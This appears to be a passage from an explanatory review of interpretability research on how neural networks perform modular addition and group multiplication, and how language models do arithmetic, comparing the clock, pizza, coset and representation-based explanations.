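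That 75% is a reason not to judge an explanation by its fit alone. If a network followed the pizza formula exactly, the best-fitting clock formula would still explain about $8/\pi^2$, or 81%, of the variance. The clock formula explained 95% in Nanda and colleagues' network, well above 81%, so that network's outputs were probably closer to the clock's than to a pure pizza's.

The tests have weaknesses too. An exact clock gives every right answer the same score, so its distance irrelevance would be 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. A high value in a real network therefore depends on variation that the clock formula doesn't explain. Constant attention adds the two embeddings with equal weight, so the high gradient symmetricity comes largely from the architecture.

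Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention between the two extremes. As attention increased, the measures changed sharply from pizza-like to clock-like, and this change occurred at higher attention in wider networks. Small changes in design therefore seemed to produce different algorithms. But only 34% of the one-layer networks, and at most 12% of the deeper ones, placed the numbers on clear circles. The clock and the pizza may therefore describe only a minority of the networks that solve the task.

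### One algorithm with many versions

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that both methods follow one general plan. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from several remainders. For example, 11 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 5.

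Numbers that share a remainder form a coset, and the Chinese remainder theorem identifies the answer as the number where several cosets overlap. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into cosets this way, so McCracken and colleagues introduced approximate cosets, which are groups of numbers that lie close together on the circle for one frequency. Each neuron is active when the answer is in such a group. Each frequency arranges the numbers in a different order, so the right answer is the one that the groups have in common.

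The effect is already visible modulo 7 with two frequencies. The table lists the clock scores by each answer's distance from the correct one.

| Distance from the right answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The right answer leads by only 0.38 with one frequency and by 1.60 with two. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for a good lead grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and the number they found in trained networks followed a logarithmic curve.

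They also examined what the first-layer neurons receive before the nonlinear function. In most cases it was close to a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$:

$$\cos(\theta_a + \phi_L) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi_R), \qquad \theta_a = \frac{2\pi f a}{n},$$

where $f$ is the frequency, $n$ is the modulus, and $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ shift the waves. This differs from the products of waves that Nanda and colleagues had fitted to their neurons. When McCracken and colleagues replaced the real values with fitted waves, networks of various designs usually stayed accurate. The later layers of transformers also needed a wave in $a+b$, as in the clock.

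Another result supports the comparison with cosets. Networks trained to add modulo 66, which is not prime, tended to use the frequencies that produce exact cosets.

McCracken and colleagues unify the clock and pizza circuits partly by describing them less precisely. They compare their plan to a general search procedure that programmers can implement in different ways, and allow that the two circuits may compute the features very differently. Someone could accept all their results and still say that Zhong and colleagues had found two algorithms. Sun and Toneva's idea of equivalence similarly depends on the level of description.

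### Whether the clock occurs at all

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from an overlapping team, makes the stronger claim that the networks called clocks compute nearly the same thing as those called pizzas, even in the first layer.

Their argument starts from the sum of two waves. If a neuron shifts both waves by the same amount $\phi$, then

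$$\cos(\theta_a+\phi) + \cos(\theta_b+\phi) = (\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b)\cos\phi - (\sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b)\sin\phi.$$

Whatever $\phi$ is, the neuron's input depends on $a$ and $b$ only through $\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b$ and $\sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b$, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza's average point. So if the two shifts are equal in every neuron at one frequency, the neurons' inputs form the pizza's disc. If the two shifts are independent, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps the positions of $a$ and $b$ separate. Neither shape is the clock's single circle.

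To find out which shape occurs in practice, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues grouped the neurons by frequency and analysed each group as a whole. They began with two of the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each kind. In both, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed a disc. This is persuasive because the supposed clock was one of the original examples, not a new network that might have learned something else.

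They then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. With either kind of attention, $a$ and $b$ were usually close together in that pair. They compared the patterns using a measure of the difference between two distributions, which is 0 when the distributions are the same. The difference was only 0.024 between ordinary and constant attention, but 0.097 and 0.124 between these and an MLP that adds the two embeddings. That MLP also had the disc. In networks with up to three layers, the shapes were again nearly the same for both kinds of attention.

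One design, an MLP that received the embeddings concatenated instead of added, behaved differently. It formed a torus, and its activation depended little on $a-b$. This network is therefore more likely to produce the even scores of the clock formula than the network first described as a clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still put it in the same family because the disc is a flattened version of the torus.

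The difference in Zhong and colleagues' measurements still needs explaining. Gradient symmetricity depends on how a network responds to small changes that move an embedding to a point that represents no number. The disc describes only what happens with actual input numbers, so two networks can agree on all of them and still respond differently to such changes. Distance irrelevance is calculated from the final scores, which combine several frequencies after a nonlinear step, so two networks with similar discs can produce different patterns of scores.

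The original tests may therefore have detected a real difference in the outputs but not two different algorithms. The remaining 1% of the variance could still matter to the output, but McCracken and colleagues' replacement experiments make this less likely, because networks usually kept their accuracy when only the simple waves remained.

More recent work uses tests that the whole family of algorithms should pass. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) kept only the average and five wave components of an MLP's activations, and the MLP could still do modular addition. Its performance also depended on those components. The test confirms that the network uses a few waves, but it doesn't distinguish the clock from the pizza, since both use them.

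The choice of waves can also make a related task look more different than it is. Earlier researchers had reported that networks trained on modular multiplication seem to use all frequencies, with no simple pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) instead describes multiplication with waves suited to it. Modulo 5, for example, the powers of 2 are

$$2^0 = 1, \quad 2^1 = 2, \quad 2^2 = 4, \quad 2^3 = 3.$$

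To multiply 3 by 4 modulo 5, we can write both numbers as powers of 2, with exponents 3 and 2, and add the exponents to get 5. Powers of 2 modulo 5 repeat every four steps, so an exponent of 5 is equivalent to an exponent of 1, and the answer is $2^1 = 2$. A network that adds exponents on a circle would look disorganised to a researcher who arranged the numbers in their usual order.

### Two explanations of group multiplication

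The numbers in modular addition form a group, a set whose members can be combined, and the combining undone, according to certain rules. Another group is $S_5$, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Multiplying two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order matters.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained an MLP with one hidden layer on this task and extended the clock to explain it. Their explanation uses representations, which assign a matrix $\rho(g)$ to each element $g$ of the group so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. The network supposedly computes $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$ and gives each answer $c$ the score

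$$\operatorname{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1}),$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when $c = ab$. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, twice the clock's.

Chughtai and colleagues found that two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. One records whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps, and the other uses four-by-four matrices. The same two made up nearly all of the embedding weights. Keeping only the part of the scores that these representations explained reduced the network's loss on new examples by 70%. Networks from different training runs learned different representations, so the researchers concluded that the general method was universal but the particular circuits were not.

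Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task and explained it with cosets. One such coset is the set of all 24 rearrangements that move the first object to the third place. Each neuron receives one signal from each input, and these signals cancel when the product belongs to the neuron's coset. Otherwise, the neuron is active and raises the scores of all answers outside that coset. Together, many neurons with different cosets leave only the right answer.

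The two explanations seem to be rivals, because in one the network multiplies matrices and in the other it eliminates sets of answers. Stander and colleagues themselves advised treating proposed mechanisms as theories until researchers have tested them thoroughly.

### What the accuracy bounds showed

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both teams had missed. It is a set of points that the matrices $\rho$ only rearrange, which they call a $\rho$-set. For example, each of the six ways to rearrange three objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection of an equilateral triangle that rearranges its corners. For $S_5$, the corresponding figure has five corners, evenly spaced in four dimensions.

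They proposed that the network gives answer $z$ to the inputs $x$ and $y$ a score of the form

$$-\sum_{b,\,b'} \big(b \cdot \rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,b'\big)\ \text{ReLU}\big[v \cdot (b-b')\big],$$

where $b$ and $b'$ run over the corners and $v$ is a fixed vector. When $z$ is right, $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$ moves nothing, so the first factor is just $b \cdot b'$. With corners at distance 1 from the centre, this is 1 when $b$ and $b'$ are the same corner and $-1/4$ otherwise. But the ReLU factor is 0 when they are the same, so every term that counts has a first factor of $-1/4$, the lowest possible value. A wrong answer can turn some of these factors into 1, which lowers the score.

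Wu and colleagues proved that an input to a neuron has this structure exactly when it uses a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed. The two earlier teams had found different properties of the same neurons. Neither property fully explains how the neurons combine to produce the answer, because Chughtai and colleagues left the ReLU step unexplained and Stander and colleagues' explanation allowed too many possible choices of weights.

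Wu and colleagues compared the explanations by using each one to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. For each explanation, they built an idealised network that follows it exactly. For each pair of inputs, they calculated how far this network scores the right answer above any wrong one, and the most that the real network's scores could reduce that lead. If the lead is 5 and the reduction can't exceed 3, the real network must be right. If the reduction could be 6, the pair doesn't count towards the bound, even if the real network gets it right.

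Anyone can find the exact accuracy without an explanation by trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs. An explanation is useful here only if it gives a good bound with less work. The $\rho$-set explanation makes the idealised network so symmetrical that one pair is enough to check its answers. The researchers trained 100 networks on $S_5$ and got these results:

| Method of proof | Average guaranteed accuracy |
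|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% |
| Cosets | 0% |
| $\rho$-sets, all 100 networks | 50.4% |
| $\rho$-sets, only the 55 networks that matched the explanation | 91.7% |

The $\rho$-set proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. The average guarantee was 50.4%, but 45 networks had a guarantee of at least 95% and about half had none. Essentially all of the average comes from the 55 matching networks, whose own average was 91.7%, since 55% of 91.7% is 50.4%.

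The explanation was wrong about the other 45 networks, because either $v$ changed from one pair of corners to another or some pairs were missing. Wu and colleagues noticed this only because their proofs had failed. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams had described, so those descriptions apply more widely than Wu and colleagues' explanation, but they explain less.

The 0% bound is weaker evidence against the coset explanation than it looks. To turn an informal explanation into a proof, researchers have to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves open, and Wu and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. A high bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a bound of 0% may only mean that the explanation is incomplete or the proof is poor.

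Interventions had not settled the dispute either. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be right, and the results again favored that explanation. The original interventions were only weak evidence for it, because they could succeed when it was false.

The new explanation also accounts for a puzzling result from Chughtai and colleagues. Networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another, which matrix size can't explain because it is the same for both. The smallest $\rho$-set has 5 vectors for the first representation and 10 for the second. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair, so the first takes 25 neurons and the second takes 100.

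A good bound covers every input, which ablations on a sample can't do, but it doesn't prove that an explanation is unique, since another idealised network might give an equally good bound. Proving a bound would be more valuable for a language model, where trying every input is impossible, but it would require a far more complete explanation than anyone has of such a model.

### How language models add

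Studies of arithmetic in language models have examined different units. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) studied MLP neurons and argued that models add with many narrow heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied activations and argued that models place numbers on a helix and rotate them, much as in the clock algorithm. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used an attribution graph and found parallel paths for the rough size of the answer and its last digit.

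Suppose a model has to add 47 and 28. In simplified form, the accounts might explain the answer, 75, as follows.

| Account | Unit | How the model reaches 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristics | Neuron | Some neurons favour answers in the seventies, and others favour answers that end in 5 |
| Helix | Direction in activation space | The model combines the positions of 47 and 28 by rotation |
| Parallel paths | Sparse feature | One path estimates "about 75", and another finds that 7 + 8 ends in 5 |

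These descriptions overlap a lot. A helix records size along its length and remainders around its turns. If one turn covers ten numbers, a neuron can respond to

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(s-5)}{10}\right),$$

where $s$ is the sum. This is 1 when $s$ ends in 5 and 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6. With a threshold of 0.9, the neuron would be active only for sums that end in 5. A researcher who looked at the neuron would find a heuristic, while one who looked at the activations it reads would find a circle. In an attribution graph, the same computation could appear as part of the last-digit path.

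The paths also have to work together. "Ends in 5" fits 65, 75 and 85, and "about 75" fits several neighbouring numbers. If the estimate is off by less than 5, only one number fits both. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes addition in language models as several parallel computations that are each ambiguous but together identify the answer. It also credits both Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark with finding numbers on several circles in models that do ordinary addition, which makes their accounts look less opposed.

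The accounts conflict over how the model gets from 7 and 8 to a last digit of 5. It might have a separate rule for each pair of digits, or it might rotate the position of 7 on a circle by the angle for 8. Both methods would produce a last digit on a circle, so reading the result can't distinguish between them, but removing neurons might. If the model uses separate rules, removing the neurons for the pair 7 and 8 should damage sums such as 47 + 28 and 17 + 38 but not 46 + 28. If it uses rotation, removing a few neurons should cause smaller errors across many combinations of digits.

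*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-10 mechanism for ordinary addition and for counting months, weekdays and hours, rather than a separate mechanism for each cycle. To find the month six months after August, for example, it would add 8 and 6 to get 14, then convert 14 to 2, for February. A small network trained only to add modulo 12 would not need to compute the 14 first.

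This is evidence against the view that the model uses separate heuristics for each kind of question. It doesn't show whether the model uses rotation or rules for pairs of digits, because the model could reuse either method for both months and hours.

Even a clear result for Llama might not apply to other models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that every language model it examined had wave patterns in its representations of numbers, but only some of these representations arranged the numbers so that a linear classifier could separate them by their remainder after division. In models trained only on addition, the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, determined whether waves appeared. When each number was a single token, several strategies worked, and the representation a model learned depended on the optimiser, which adjusts the weights during training. If researchers find heuristics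 in one model and rotation in another, the findings may therefore both be correct, and only tests on the same model can show whether the explanations conflict.
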